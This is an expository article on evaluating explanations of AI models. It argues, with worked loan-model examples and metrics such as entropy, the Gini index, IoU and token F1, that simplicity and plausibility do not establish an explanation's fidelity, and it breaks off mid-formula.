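# Simplicity and Plausibility as Criteria for Explanations of AI Models, and Why They Do Not Show That an Explanation Is Reliable

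## Simplicity, plausibility and fidelity of explanations

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of AI research that tries to explain why AI models do what they do. Most capable models are hard to interpret. A neural network turns an input into an output through arithmetic on millions or billions of numbers, which a training procedure adjusted until the outputs were right. Anyone with access to the network can look at those numbers, but they can't tell from them why it rejected a loan application or flagged a scan. Researchers call such a model a black box. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on the state of the field, hold that a basic understanding of why AI models produce their outputs is still missing.

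An explanation is the information a person receives about why a model produced an output, and it can take several forms. A feature attribution scores each part of the input for its influence on the output. For images, these scores usually appear as a heatmap over the picture. A surrogate model is a simple model, such as a short list of rules, that researchers fit to imitate the complex one and offer as its explanation. An explanation by example presents a case, such as a typical member of the class or a slightly altered input that would have received a different output. A text explanation gives the reason in ordinary sentences, and a language model can write one about its own answer. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of methods for evaluating explanations, also covers concept explanations, which score recognisable properties, such as a visual pattern, instead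 of single pixels.

Two methods can give conflicting explanations of the same output from the same model, so readers need a standard for telling a good explanation from a bad one. Researchers have proposed many such standards.

### Parsimony, plausibility, fidelity and stability

A parsimonious explanation is short and simple. A rule with two conditions is more parsimonious than a rule with twenty, and a heatmap that marks one small region is more parsimonious than one that marks half the picture. The argument for parsimony is that people struggle with too much information, so a long explanation may fail to inform anyone even if every part of it is true.

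Plausibility is the degree to which an explanation matches people's expectations and so convinces them. If a model labels a photograph "dog", most people expect the dog to be the reason, so they find a heatmap that highlights the dog more plausible than one that highlights the lawn.

Fidelity, which many papers call faithfulness, is the degree to which an explanation correctly and completely reflects what drove the model's output. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, describe correctness as "nothing but the truth" and completeness as "the whole truth". If three regions of an image were decisive, a heatmap that marks only one of them is correct but incomplete, while one that marks all three and a patch of irrelevant sky is complete but partly incorrect. Both give the reader a wrong picture of the model, which is why Dembinsky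 and colleagues treat correctness and completeness as a single criterion. Fidelity can also conflict with plausibility. If the model relied on the lawn, the heatmap of the lawn is faithful even if it seems implausible to the reader.

An explanation is reliable if it has both fidelity and stability. Stability means that the explanation does not change when nothing relevant has changed. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (Stefanowski, 2026) lists two separate requirements for stability: identical examples should have identical explanations, and similar examples should have the same explanation. A method can meet one requirement and fail the other. A method that draws random samples may give two different explanations for the same input, while a method without randomness may give a very different heatmap after someone alters a few pixels that the model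 ignores.

### A loan model with a hidden exception

An explanation can be simple and plausible without being faithful to the model. Suppose a bank uses a model that approves applicants with incomes above 40,000 but refuses everyone in one postcode. Of 1,000 applicants, 50 live in that postcode, and 30 of those 50 have incomes above 40,000. The bank explains that the model "approves incomes above 40,000."

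The explanation has one condition, so it is about as simple as possible. It is also plausible, since most people expect a lender to look at income. A common way to test its fidelity is to use it as a surrogate model and count how often its predictions match the real decisions. Outside the postcode, they match for all 950 applicants. Inside it, the explanation wrongly predicts approval for the 30 higher earners, whom the model refuses, and correctly predicts refusal for the other 20. Agreement is therefore (950 + 20) / 1,000, or 97%, overall, but only 20 / 50, or 40%, within the postcode.

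Even 40% overstates how well the explanation works, because it correctly predicts the outcome for the 20 lower earners in the postcode but gives the wrong reason. They would conclude that a higher income would get them the loan, when it would not. The explanation therefore misleads all 50 people to whom the exception applies. A stability test would not catch the fault, because every applicant receives the same sentence every time.

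The explanation "it approves incomes above 40,000, except in this postcode" is faithful because it matches every decision. But it is longer, and a reader who expects lenders to judge people by income may find it harder to believe. Someone who chose between the two explanations only by simplicity and plausibility would choose the wrong one and miss the postcode exception, which an auditor looking for discrimination needs to know about.

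### Two stages of explaining

The loan explanation was already wrong before any applicant read it, and a distinction in *XAI Handbook* (Palacio, Lucieri and colleagues, 2021) helps locate the error. *XAI Handbook* divides explaining into two stages. The first describes facts about the model, such as the values of its parameters or the sensitivity of its output to each pixel. In the second, a person interprets the description by assigning a meaning to it. In one example, an attribution method gives high scores to the pixels on a chicken's beak. These scores are facts about a computation, from which the reader infers that the model detected the beak and connects it with chickens.

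Either stage can fail while the other succeeds. A method can produce false information that the reader understands perfectly, as with the bank's rule, or true information that the reader misunderstands, for instance by taking red for a low score when it stands for a high one. *GFGE* (Zhong, 2026) describes a version of this scheme in which an analyst examines evidence from the data, the model and its output, and selects an account to pass on. The recipient then reads that account with a different set of assumptions. Two people may interpret the same display differently, and communicating an account does not guarantee that anyone understands it.

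Parsimony and plausibility make an explanation easier for the reader to take in and accept. Fidelity and stability concern how the information in the explanation is produced, which the reader normally cannot observe. The reader therefore cannot tell from a strange-looking heatmap whether the model used the wrong evidence or the explanation method misrepresented a sound model, a difficulty that both Dembinsky and colleagues and Nauta and colleagues describe. A sensible-looking heatmap is also ambiguous, because it may accurately reflect a sound model or hide the faults of a bad one.

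### Seven criteria in two groups

The 2025 review by Dembinsky and colleagues is organised around the two-stage view. They use the term VXAI for evaluating XAI by computation, without human test subjects. They searched three research databases for surveys, most recently on 15 January 2025, and followed the references to the papers that first proposed each metric. They reviewed 1,459 papers, screened 866 in full and kept 362, whose metrics they merged into 41 groups. To organise the metrics, they defined seven criteria for a good explanation, two for interpretability and five for technical quality.

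| Criterion | Group | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Parsimony | Interpretability | The explanation is concise |
| Plausibility | Interpretability | The explanation agrees with human expectations |
| Coverage | Technical | Every case has an explanation |
| Fidelity | Technical | The explanation reflects the model's true reasoning |
| Continuity | Technical | Similar cases have similar explanations |
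| Consistency | Technical | Repeated runs on one case give the same explanation |
| Efficiency | Technical | The method is fast and works for many models |

Continuity and consistency together correspond to stability. Coverage and efficiency are conveniences, and a method can have both while producing nonsense.

The review states that parsimony and plausibility "facilitate understanding but do not assess whether an explanation is actually reliable". It makes this claim while discussing which criteria matter most, where it ranks fidelity first, and supports it by reasoning from the definitions. The metrics it collects also support the claim. The most common way to measure parsimony is to count something in the explanation, such as rules, highlighted features or words, which a person can do without access to the model. The same explanation would get the same count whatever model it was meant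 to explain, so the count cannot show whether the explanation fits that model. Many fidelity metrics, by contrast, require someone to change the input or the model and observe what happens.

The review gives two extreme cases to show that no single criterion is enough. A heatmap that highlights the entire image is complete, since it leaves out nothing that mattered, but the reader learns nothing from it. A concept explanation that gives the same concept for every input is perfectly stable and very short, but almost certainly false. Because an explanation can be stable but false, reliability requires both fidelity and stability.

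*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026), by three of the review's authors, adds experimental evidence to the argument from definitions. The researchers pasted pictures of clothing onto photographic backgrounds and planted shortcuts in the training data, such as a coloured square in the corner that usually indicated the correct label. They then trained image classifiers with an added penalty for heatmaps that highlighted areas outside the garment. The share of the heatmap that fell on the garment rose by as much as 14 percentage points on average. Accuracy on images where the shortcut no longer helped rose by 1.6 points at most, and fidelity did not reliably improve. Because the shortcuts were planted, the researchers could test directly what the classifiers relied on, and they found that a heatmap's focus on the garment was a poor guide to this. The images are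 artificial, however, and natural shortcuts may behave differently.

### How the distinction developed

In *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, Herman (2017) made an early distinction between descriptive and persuasive explanations. A descriptive explanation has the highest fidelity that its format allows, while a persuasive one gives up some fidelity to suit the user's abilities, knowledge or preferences. Simplification is therefore a form of persuasion, and one of the most common. Herman's example is a decision tree 40 levels deep that a researcher cuts to 10 so that people can follow it. Herman did not object to the cut, but proposed building the full descriptive version first and simplifying it in a separate step, so that researchers control how much accuracy they trade for readability. Herman also warned that people understand and trust models more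 readily when the models match their expectations. If those expectations are wrong, an explanation can score well in user tests because it matches the users' mistakes.

The terms plausibility and faithfulness, now in general use, owe much to Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020). They defined plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to humans and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process, and they complained that many papers confuse the two. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation that the judge finds plausible. If the explanation is unfaithful, this may be the worst possible outcome, because the judge has no reason to doubt it.

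They concluded that human judgements of an explanation's quality should not be used to test its faithfulness, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and not need the explanation. The argument is strong for large neural networks but weaker for models whose workings someone already knows, such as the loan model above, where anyone can compare the explanation with the rule. They also did not accept better decisions by users as proof of faithfulness. They imagined a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn when to trust the model, even though the highlighting had nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

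Jacovi and Goldberg also thought that perfect faithfulness was unattainable, because an explanation is an approximation and loses information. They called for measuring degrees of faithfulness, which might vary between tasks or regions of the input. The two figures for the loan explanation, 97% overall and 40% in the postcode, measure faithfulness this way.

Later classifications kept the separation but drew the line in slightly different places. *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek, 2020) divides explainability into interpretability (clarity and parsimony) and fidelity (completeness and soundness). Its definition of clarity includes the demand that similar cases receive similar rationales, so it places under interpretability part of what the VXAI review counts as technical. Markus and colleagues also hold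 that models simple enough to serve as their own explanation have fidelity by design, while Jacovi and Goldberg regard this as a claim that needs testing in each case. Whether the claim holds depends largely on the model. When a short rule list makes the predictions itself, there is no second model for it to misrepresent. Researchers have made the same claim for attention weights, which record how strongly a network draws on each word of its input, but later work cast doubt on it.

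Nauta and colleagues divide explanation quality into twelve properties. Correctness, completeness, consistency and continuity concern an explanation's content, compactness (brevity) concerns its presentation, and coherence (plausibility) concerns its relation to the user. The US standards agency NIST (2021) similarly treats "meaningful" (users can understand the explanation) and "explanation accuracy" (the explanation correctly reflects the system's process) as separate principles. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) still presents plausibility and faithfulness as the two usual perspectives on evaluation. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls establishing faithfulness an open problem, because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly and the available substitutes rest on different assumptions and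 can disagree.

Evaluation practice has lagged behind the definitions. Nauta and colleagues reviewed 312 conference papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced an explanation method and found that one in three offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning a few examples that looked right. Moshkovitz and colleagues asked 34 researchers and practitioners how they had evaluated explanations in a recent project. In this small sample, 44.1% had compared the explanations with expert knowledge, which tests plausibility, and 23.5% had either not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it because the explanations matched their expectations.

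## How simplicity is measured

Most measures of parsimony are based on size. In *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) define an explanation's complexity as the mental effort a reader needs to understand it. But when they compared the formulas researchers use, they found that these measure size in various ways. A program can compute size at once, whereas measuring effort takes an experiment with readers. In the VXAI review, Dembinsky and colleagues found 51 publications that proposed ways to measure an explanation's size. These metrics form the third-largest of the review's 41 groups.

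### Counting the parts

What researchers count depends on the kind of explanation. For a feature attribution, they usually count the features with scores above a threshold, or all those with nonzero scores. Stevens and De Smedt (2022), in *Explainability in Process Outcome Prediction*, count nonzero weights for models that predict how a business process will end, such as whether a bank will grant a loan. They treat the count as a property of the explanation, not the model, so a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and is easy to inspect, can score worse with an explanation that lists 500 features than a neural network with one that lists only a few. Stevens and De Smedt measure faithfulness separately, and illustrate why with a rain forecast explained by "if the grass is green, it will rain".

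A decision tree sorts cases by a series of questions. Its depth is the largest number of questions asked about any case, and its leaves are the possible end points. A tree of depth 10 can have 1,024 leaves, so a reader can follow one case in at most ten steps but may need to study about a thousand leaves to know the whole tree. For rule sets, researchers count the rules and the conditions in each rule, and report the conditions as an average, a sum or a maximum. The bank's false explanation, "approves incomes above 40,000", is a tree of depth 1 with two leaves. The version with the postcode exception has depth 2 and three leaves, so the false explanation rates as simpler on both measures.

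Rules within a set can also overlap. If one rule approves incomes above 40,000 and another refuses applicants under 25, both apply to a 22-year-old who earns 50,000, and the reader has to work out which rule takes priority. Dembinsky and colleagues describe two measures of overlap: how often several rules cover the same case, and how many rules share the same or very similar conditions.

A counterfactual example is an altered input that would have received a different output, and it is simple if it changes little. Researchers measure both the number of features it changes and the distance between the two inputs, and these measures can rank counterfactuals differently. Suppose a bank refuses an applicant with an income of 38,000 and debts of 10,000. One counterfactual raises only the income, by 3,000. Another raises the income by 1,000 and cuts the debts by 500. The first changes fewer features,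 but the second has a smaller total change, 1,500 against 3,000. The distance also depends on how researchers weight the features. If age is one of them, they have to decide how many years count as much as 1,000 of income.

The obvious way to measure the simplicity of a text explanation is to count its words or sentences. Compressed file size works for any kind of explanation, on the assumption that explanations with few active parts compress well. But file size can disagree with a count. A heatmap that gives every pixel the same colour marks the whole image, so it has the highest possible count of marked pixels, yet it compresses to almost nothing.

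### Entropy and the Gini index

A count of features needs a threshold, and it treats a feature with 70% of the credit like one with 10%. Two other measures use the whole distribution of scores. The first is entropy. For an attribution with scores a₁, a₂ and so on, each feature's share of the total is

pᵢ = |aᵢ| / Σⱼ |aⱼ|

and the entropy is

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where ln is the natural logarithm and a share of zero adds nothing. The unit is the nat. Low entropy means that a few features have most of the credit.

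Suppose a loan model has five features: income, debt, savings, the branch and the weekday of the application. An attribution of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1, 0, 0) has an entropy of 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats. An even attribution of (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) has an entropy of ln 5 = 1.61 nats, the maximum for five features. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives the equivalent number of equally weighted features, which is about 2.2 for the concentrated attribution and 5 for the even one.

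The other measure is the Gini index, which economists use for inequality of income. Here a high value means that the credit is concentrated. Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023), in *Finding the right XAI method*, use it alongside entropy to compare heatmaps in climate science. For d features with non-negative scores, sorted from smallest to largest, it is

G = Σᵢ (2i − d − 1) aᵢ / (d Σᵢ aᵢ)

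With five features, the multipliers (2i − d − 1) are −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4. The concentrated attribution, sorted, is (0, 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.7), which gives an index of (0.4 + 2.8) / 5 = 0.64. For the even attribution, the negative and positive terms cancel, so the index is 0. The values must be sorted first, because the concentrated attribution in its original order would give −0.64.

| Attribution (income, debt, savings, branch, weekday) | Features above 0.05 | Entropy (nats) | Gini index |
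|---|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0.2, 0.1, 0, 0) | 3 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| (0, 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.7) | 3 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) | 5 | 1.61 | 0 |
| (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0.80 |

Subhash and colleagues call entropy computationally convenient but doubt that it always matches how people think of complexity.

### Why these scores cannot register a change of model

The table's second row has the same numbers as the first in a different order, giving the weekday 70% of the credit and the branch 20%. If the model decides only by income, debt and savings, this attribution is badly wrong, but all three of its scores are the same as the correct attribution's. The entropy sum does not depend on the order of its terms, and the Gini formula sorts the numbers, which discards which feature each one belongs to.

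Like simple counts, these scores are functions P(e) of the explanation e alone, while fidelity is a function F(e, f) of both the explanation and the model f. If a bank replaces its model but keeps issuing the old explanation, only F can change.

The bank could run its explanation method again on the new model, and the new explanation might have a different score. Bommer and colleagues trained two networks of different designs to recognise the decade of a temperature map, and the Gini-based scores of several explanation methods differed between the two. But the networks affected the scores only through the heatmaps. A method that draws the same heatmap for every model gets the same score each time, and if the heatmap does change, the score cannot show whether it changed in the right way.

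Dembinsky and colleagues sort metrics into five levels by how closely they involve the model. Metrics at the lowest level are "fully independent of the model" and use only the explanation and the input. Four of the five groups of parsimony metrics are at this level: size, overlap, the minimality of counterfactuals, and cohesion. Counts, entropy and the Gini index are the same for 100 marked pixels whether they form one block or lie scattered across the picture. Cohesion metrics capture this difference, for example by measuring the area of the smallest box that contains all the marked pixels, but a block in the wrong corner scores as well as one in the right place. The fifth group, one level higher, measures how much information the explanation carries about the input, and less information counts as simpler. Its formula compares the explanation with the input and leaves out the model's output.

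One exception is effective complexity, a measure described by Subhash and colleagues that does query the model. It holds fixed the features that the explanation ranks highest, varies the rest, and finds the smallest number that must stay fixed for the model's output to remain nearly the same. For the correct loan attribution and a strict tolerance, that number is 3, because changing the branch and the weekday has no effect when income, debt and savings are fixed. For the shuffled attribution it is 5, because income and debt come last in its ranking. The measure detects the error because it also tests fidelity. A high number may therefore mean that the model uses many features or that the explanation ranks them wrongly.

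### Short explanations made of complicated parts

Counting the parts of an explanation gives little information about how hard each part is to understand. Nauta and colleagues therefore separate compactness, the length of an explanation, from covariate complexity, the complexity of the features it uses. Three concepts such as "stripes", "hooves" and "grass" are easier to understand than scores for 5,000 pixels. Subhash and colleagues report that researchers have counted the "cognitive chunks" in rule sets, which are the distinct concepts a reader has to know. Each concept counts once, even if several rules use it.

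Larger units can also hide complexity. The rule "refuse if the credit score is below 600" has one condition, but the credit score may come from a formula with forty variables. Using the score in place of those variables shortens the rule without making the decision simpler. Similarly, a concept explanation that mentions "stripes" depends on a procedure for detecting stripes, which a count of concepts leaves out.

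An explanation can also be short for each case but long over a whole dataset. If a method explains every image with a single concept but needs a thousand different concepts for a thousand images, a reader can take in any one explanation quickly and still has a thousand concepts to learn. Wang, Tan and Wang (2024), in *Probabilistic Conceptual Explainers*, give the two properties separate names. Sparsity is the share of concepts with a weight near zero in the explanation of one image, and parsimony is the total number of concepts, K, that the method uses. (Sparse autoencoders raise the same distinction inside language models.)

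They tested six explanation methods on a vision transformer, an image classifier that processes a picture as a sequence of patches. Their own method, PACE, used 100 concepts. LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour near one input, had 768 units, one for each number in the classifier's internal description of a patch. The average share of near-zero weights over four datasets was 0.64 for PACE and 0.55 for LIME. Because LIME has many more units, these similar shares leave about 346 active units per image for LIME and about 36 for PACE.

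The experiment also shows that sparsity implies little about faithfulness, which Wang and colleagues measured by training a simple classifier to predict the transformer's output from the explanation alone. LIME was fairly sparse but scored only 0.16 for faithfulness. A saliency method, which rates units by how strongly the output reacts to small changes, scored 0.00 for sparsity and 0.64 for faithfulness. PACE did well on both measures, so a method can be both sparse and faithful. The faithfulness test is limited, however, because an explanation may contain enough information to predict an output without identifying what the model used to produce it.

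### Why scores are hard to compare

Small choices in the calculation can reverse a ranking. If researchers count the features that score above 0.15, the concentrated loan attribution has two and the even one has five. If they raise the threshold to 0.25, the concentrated attribution has one and the even one has none, so the even one now looks simpler. Dividing each score by the largest score instead of by the total can reverse the ranking again. The concentrated attribution becomes (1, 0.29, 0.14, 0, 0) and the even one becomes five ones, so with the threshold still at 0.25, the concentrated attribution has two features and the even one has five.

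The number of inputs also affects these measures. Suppose the bank adds 95 inputs that the model ignores, and the attribution correctly gives them all zero. The entropy stays at 0.80, but the Gini index rises from 0.64 to 0.98, although the explanation still includes only the same three features. The maximum possible entropy also rises, from 1.61 to 4.61 nats. A score from a dataset with five columns therefore cannot be compared directly with one from a dataset with a hundred.

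Bommer and colleagues tried to put their metrics on a common scale by comparing each method with random heatmaps, so that 0 means no better than random and 1 means perfect. By entropy, the heatmaps were hardly simpler than random ones, but by the Gini index some were clearly better, with scores of up to 0.47. The researchers attributed the poor entropy scores to the natural variability of climate data, but the formulas themselves probably contributed. A heatmap that spread its credit evenly over a tenth of the 13,680 points in their temperature maps would score about 0.85 by the Gini index but only 0.23 by entropy, because entropy grows with the logarithm of the number of points.

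There is also no agreed value at which an explanation becomes simple enough. Dembinsky and colleagues found that few metrics of any kind have clear thresholds or benchmarks. One measure of size penalises only what exceeds an allowance, but someone still has to choose the allowance. The review suggests comparing explanations with random or naive ones instead, as Bommer and colleagues did. This shows whether a method beats a poor alternative, but not whether the result is simple enough for a reader. Tests with readers could provide a threshold, though it would depend on the reader and the task.

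Comparing different kinds of explanation is even harder, because there is no common unit for leaves, coefficients and words. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared sixteen kinds of interpretable model on 216 datasets. They used sparsity as a proxy for interpretability in linear models and tree size in decision trees. They judged that no objective measure would allow a consistent comparison across all these models, and ranked them mainly by how well they predicted.

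### Perfect scores for useless explanations

The easiest way to get a perfect parsimony score is to give the same short explanation every time. Suppose a program attributes every loan decision entirely to income. Its attribution is always (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), the last row of the table. The entropy is 0, the lowest possible, and the Gini index is 0.80, the highest possible with five features. The program uses one concept for the whole dataset. Because its explanations carry no information about the individual applicant, it also gets a perfect score on the information measure.

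The program never uses the model. Its explanation is correct if the model happens to use only income and wrong otherwise, and its scores are the same in both cases. Testing whether different inputs receive different explanations would reveal the problem, and Dembinsky and colleagues list such a test under plausibility. But a slightly less crude program could choose one feature according to the applicant's account number. Its explanations would vary between applicants, stay the same when the program is rerun and still consist of a single feature, but they would have no connection to the model.

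Counterfactuals also have a trivial case. The smallest possible change to an input is no change, which gives a distance of zero and no altered features. Such a "counterfactual" explains nothing because the output stays the same, but only querying the model can show this.

Such cases matter in practice because many methods optimise the same quantities that researchers later use to judge them. LIME, as Subhash and colleagues set it out, looks for the explanation that minimises

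infidelity + λ × complexity

where complexity may be the number of nonzero coefficients and λ is a number that sets the price of each one. A larger λ produces a shorter explanation. If λ is large enough, the best solution has no features at all and predicts the same output for every input, which is a constant explanation again. The length of the result therefore depends partly on the researchers' choice of λ, and a low count is no independent evidence that the method found a simple pattern in the model.

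Dembinsky and colleagues raise the same concern about counterfactual methods, many of which minimise the distance to the original input when constructing the example. A small distance in the result therefore mostly confirms that the optimisation worked. The review cites Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.

The evaluation of PACE shows how this can affect a comparison between methods. PACE's training objective rewards concepts that let a simple linear model predict the transformer's output and that stay similar when someone alters the image. Wang and colleagues then scored all six methods on how well a linear classifier could predict the output from the explanation (faithfulness) and how much the explanation changed when they altered the image (stability, where lower is better). PACE came first on both, with 0.72 against 0.64 for the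 runner-up in faithfulness, and 0.11 against 0.43 in stability. The scores came from images outside the training set, so they do not merely reflect memorised examples. But the other methods were not trained for these particular tests, which may partly explain PACE's lead. A more independent test would use a criterion outside the training objective, such as whether the transformer's output changes when someone removes a supposedly important concept from the image.

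## How plausibility is measured

A program can compute an explanation's size from the explanation alone, but to compute its plausibility it also needs a record of what people expect. Researchers either ask people to judge the explanation itself, or ask them to mark the reasons for the correct answer and then use a formula to compare the explanation with those marks. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (Jin et al., 2023) treats human judgement as plausibility in the broad sense and the formula as a narrower, cheaper and more common approximation.

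Plausibility is a popular criterion. Nauta and colleagues reviewed 312 papers, 181 of which contained a quantitative evaluation. Jin and colleagues report that 68 of those 181 (37.6%) measured plausibility, making it the most frequently measured of the review's twelve properties. They also cite a study of 25 machine-learning practitioners in which 32% chose an explanation method for its plausibility.

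### Judgements by people

A direct way to measure plausibility is to ask people how convincing they find an explanation. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2019) reports nearly 3,000 judgements from 390 crowdworkers. The workers compared pairs of rules produced by learning algorithms, on a five-step scale from a strong preference for one rule to a strong preference for the other. The researchers chose topics, such as traffic accidents and film ratings, on which most people could understand a rule but not reliably judge whether it was valid. They told the workers they need not check the facts: "What we are interested in is your perception of their plausibility." The ratings therefore measure how convincing a rule seems to someone who does not know whether it is true.

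Fürnkranz and colleagues distinguish plausibility from comprehensibility and justifiability, which raters could easily confuse with it. One model is more plausible than another if the user is more likely to accept it, more comprehensible if people make fewer mistakes when they apply it to new cases, and more justifiable if it violates fewer constraints from the user's prior knowledge. For example, a rule that temperatures rise on odd-numbered days and fall on even-numbered days is comprehensible but not justifiable.

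A rule can also be comprehensible and justifiable but unconvincing. Users gave high ratings to a rule that cities with many events have a high quality of living. They gave low ratings to a rule that required at least one record made in the city and at least 22 companies or organisations, although it contradicted nothing they knew.

A rating scale leaves each rater to decide what "plausible" means. *Rubrik's Cube* (Galvan-Sosa, Gaudeau and colleagues, 2025) provides a marking scheme instead. One yes-or-no item requires the evidence in the explanation to be plausible and consistent with human reasoning. Raters reach this item only if the explanation contains evidence and has met six earlier requirements. One of these is conciseness, so a wordy explanation fails before anyone judges its plausibility. The scheme has no item for fidelity because the researchers wanted it to work for any explanation,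 including those people write about their own answers.

Two human experts applied the scheme to 920 explanations. Their agreement was 0.86 for the type of explanation and 0.88 for the detailed items, on a measure the researchers designed for the scheme. These figures cover the whole scheme, so agreement on plausibility alone may be higher or lower.

Ratings also depend on who gives them. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) criticize most evaluations for ignoring the raters' expertise. A layperson may find a medical explanation convincing because it uses technical terms, while a doctor notices that the reasoning is flawed. Even experts, however, cannot see what the model did. Dembinsky and colleagues cite evidence that ratings of the same explanation also vary with the task and the rater's cultural background.

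### Overlap with human rationales

A human rationale is the part of an input that annotators marked as the reason for the correct answer. For example, annotators might classify the ten-word film review "The acting was truly dreadful and we left early yesterday" as negative and mark words 3, 4 and 5 ("was truly dreadful"). A model also classifies the review as negative, and a feature attribution for that model gives its highest scores to words 4, 5 and 9 ("truly", "dreadful" and "early").

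Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of words in both sets divided by the number in at least one of them. If H is the human rationale and E the explanation, then

IoU = |H ∩ E| / |H ∪ E| = 2 / 4 = 0.5

For images, the same formula compares areas instead of words.

Token F1 combines two proportions. (A token is a word or part of a word.) Precision is the share of the explanation's words that the annotators also marked, and recall is the share of the annotators' words that the explanation includes. Both are 2/3 here, so

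F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.67

For a single text, F1 equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so the two measures rank explanations in the same order. Their averages over several texts can rank them differently. Suppose method A matches the annotators perfectly on one review and has no overlap with them on another, while method B has an IoU of 0.4 on both. Method A has the higher average IoU (0.5 against 0.4), but method B has the higher average F1 (0.57 against 0.5).

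Both measures need a cut-off, which in this example is the top three words. The area under the precision-recall curve uses the whole ranking instead. Researchers add one word at a time from the top of the ranking, plot precision against recall at each step and calculate the area under the curve. They often estimate this area by averaging the precision at each rank where a word from the human rationale appears. If the attribution ranks the words 4, 5, 9 and then 3, these precisions are 1/1, 2/2 and 3/4, with an average of 0.92.

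The pointing game uses only the word or pixel with the highest score. If it lies inside the human rationale, the explanation counts as a hit, and a method's result is its share of hits over a dataset. The table compares three rankings whose top three items overlap equally with the human rationale.

| Words ranked by score | IoU, top three | Token F1, top three | Area under curve | Pointing game |
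|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 5, 9, 3, then the others | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.92 | Hit |
| 4, 5, 9, then the others, 3 last | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.77 | Hit |
| 9, 3, 4, 5, then the others | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.64 | Miss |

ERASER, a benchmark that DeYoung and colleagues published in 2020, contains seven text datasets with human rationales. Its plausibility scores are token F1, the area under the precision-recall curve for graded attributions, and a version of intersection over union (IoU) that counts a marked passage as a match if its overlap with a human passage exceeds 0.5. Researchers calculate its separate faithfulness scores by deleting words and running the model again.

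Dembinsky and colleagues warn that trivial methods, such as always highlighting the centre of the image, can get high overlap scores because photographers tend to put the subject there. Large objects also make the pointing game easy. If a dog fills 60% of a picture, a randomly chosen pixel has a 60% chance of scoring a hit.

For text explanations, the human reference is usually a written reason, and researchers use scores from machine translation and summarisation to compare its wording with the explanation's. BLEU measures how much of the explanation's wording occurs in the human text, and ROUGE is mainly used to measure how much of the human text's wording occurs in the explanation. An explanation can score highly even if it gives the wrong reason. Suppose the human text is "The bank refused the loan because the income was too low." The explanation "The bank refused the loan because the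 debt was too high" shares nine of its eleven words but gives a different reason. "The applicant earned too little" gives the same reason but shares only "the" and "too".

A language model judge can recognise such a paraphrase and costs less than human raters. Galvan-Sosa and colleagues tested six language models as raters and found that GPT-4o came closest to their two experts. They then used it alone to rate another 4,140 explanations. With GPT-4o as the third rater, agreement on their first measure was 0.84 for the type of explanation and 0.86 for the detailed items, almost as high as between the experts. But the language models tended to favour one type of explanation, which may have inflated these figures, and a second measure designed to deal with this gave only 0.48. GPT-4o had also written some of the explanations, and language models tend to rate their own writing more highly, so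 the researchers did not use it for the final verdict of good or bad.

### Annotators who disagree

Overlap scores treat the human rationale as a fixed standard, but annotators often mark different reasons for the same answer. Suppose a second annotator of the film review marks words 5, 8 and 9 ("dreadful", "left" and "early"). The two annotators marked five different words between them and agree on only one, so their IoU is 0.2. The model's explanation, words 4, 5 and 9, has an IoU of 0.5 with each annotator, so it agrees with each of them more than they agree with each other.

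Researchers who need a single standard have to decide how to merge the two rationales. The same explanation has an IoU of 0.6 if they keep every word that either annotator marked, but 0.33 if they keep only the word that both marked, so a plausibility score means little without the merging rule. It also helps to compare the score with the agreement between annotators, since an IoU of 0.5 may be poor on a task where people nearly always mark the same words and excellent on one where they rarely do.

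Herrewijnen and colleagues think that some of this variation is legitimate and that evaluations should preserve it. In hate speech detection, annotators with different backgrounds and values may disagree about whether a post is hateful and which words make it so. If evaluators merge their answers into one reference, an explanation that matches a defensible minority reading counts as implausible. Herrewijnen and colleagues propose accepting several valid explanations for such tasks and having domain experts check that the metric suits the task.

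### Measures without annotators

Collecting human rationales is expensive, and many measures do not use them. In the VXAI review by Dembinsky and colleagues, twelve of the 41 groups of metrics address plausibility, and only one of the twelve uses human rationales. The other eleven rely instead on assumptions about what people find plausible.

Researchers usually assume that people believe counterfactual examples that resemble real data. If a bank tells a 20-year-old applicant that 30 years of employment would have secured the loan, the example is impossible and therefore unconvincing. Researchers can detect such cases without involving the model, either by measuring the distance to the nearest real applicants or by using a program that looks for outliers.

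Another check uses autoencoders, which are networks trained to compress data and then reconstruct it. An autoencoder reconstructs familiar data well and unfamiliar data badly. Researchers train one on approved applicants and another on refused applicants, and then calculate

reconstruction error of the "approved" autoencoder / reconstruction error of the "refused" autoencoder

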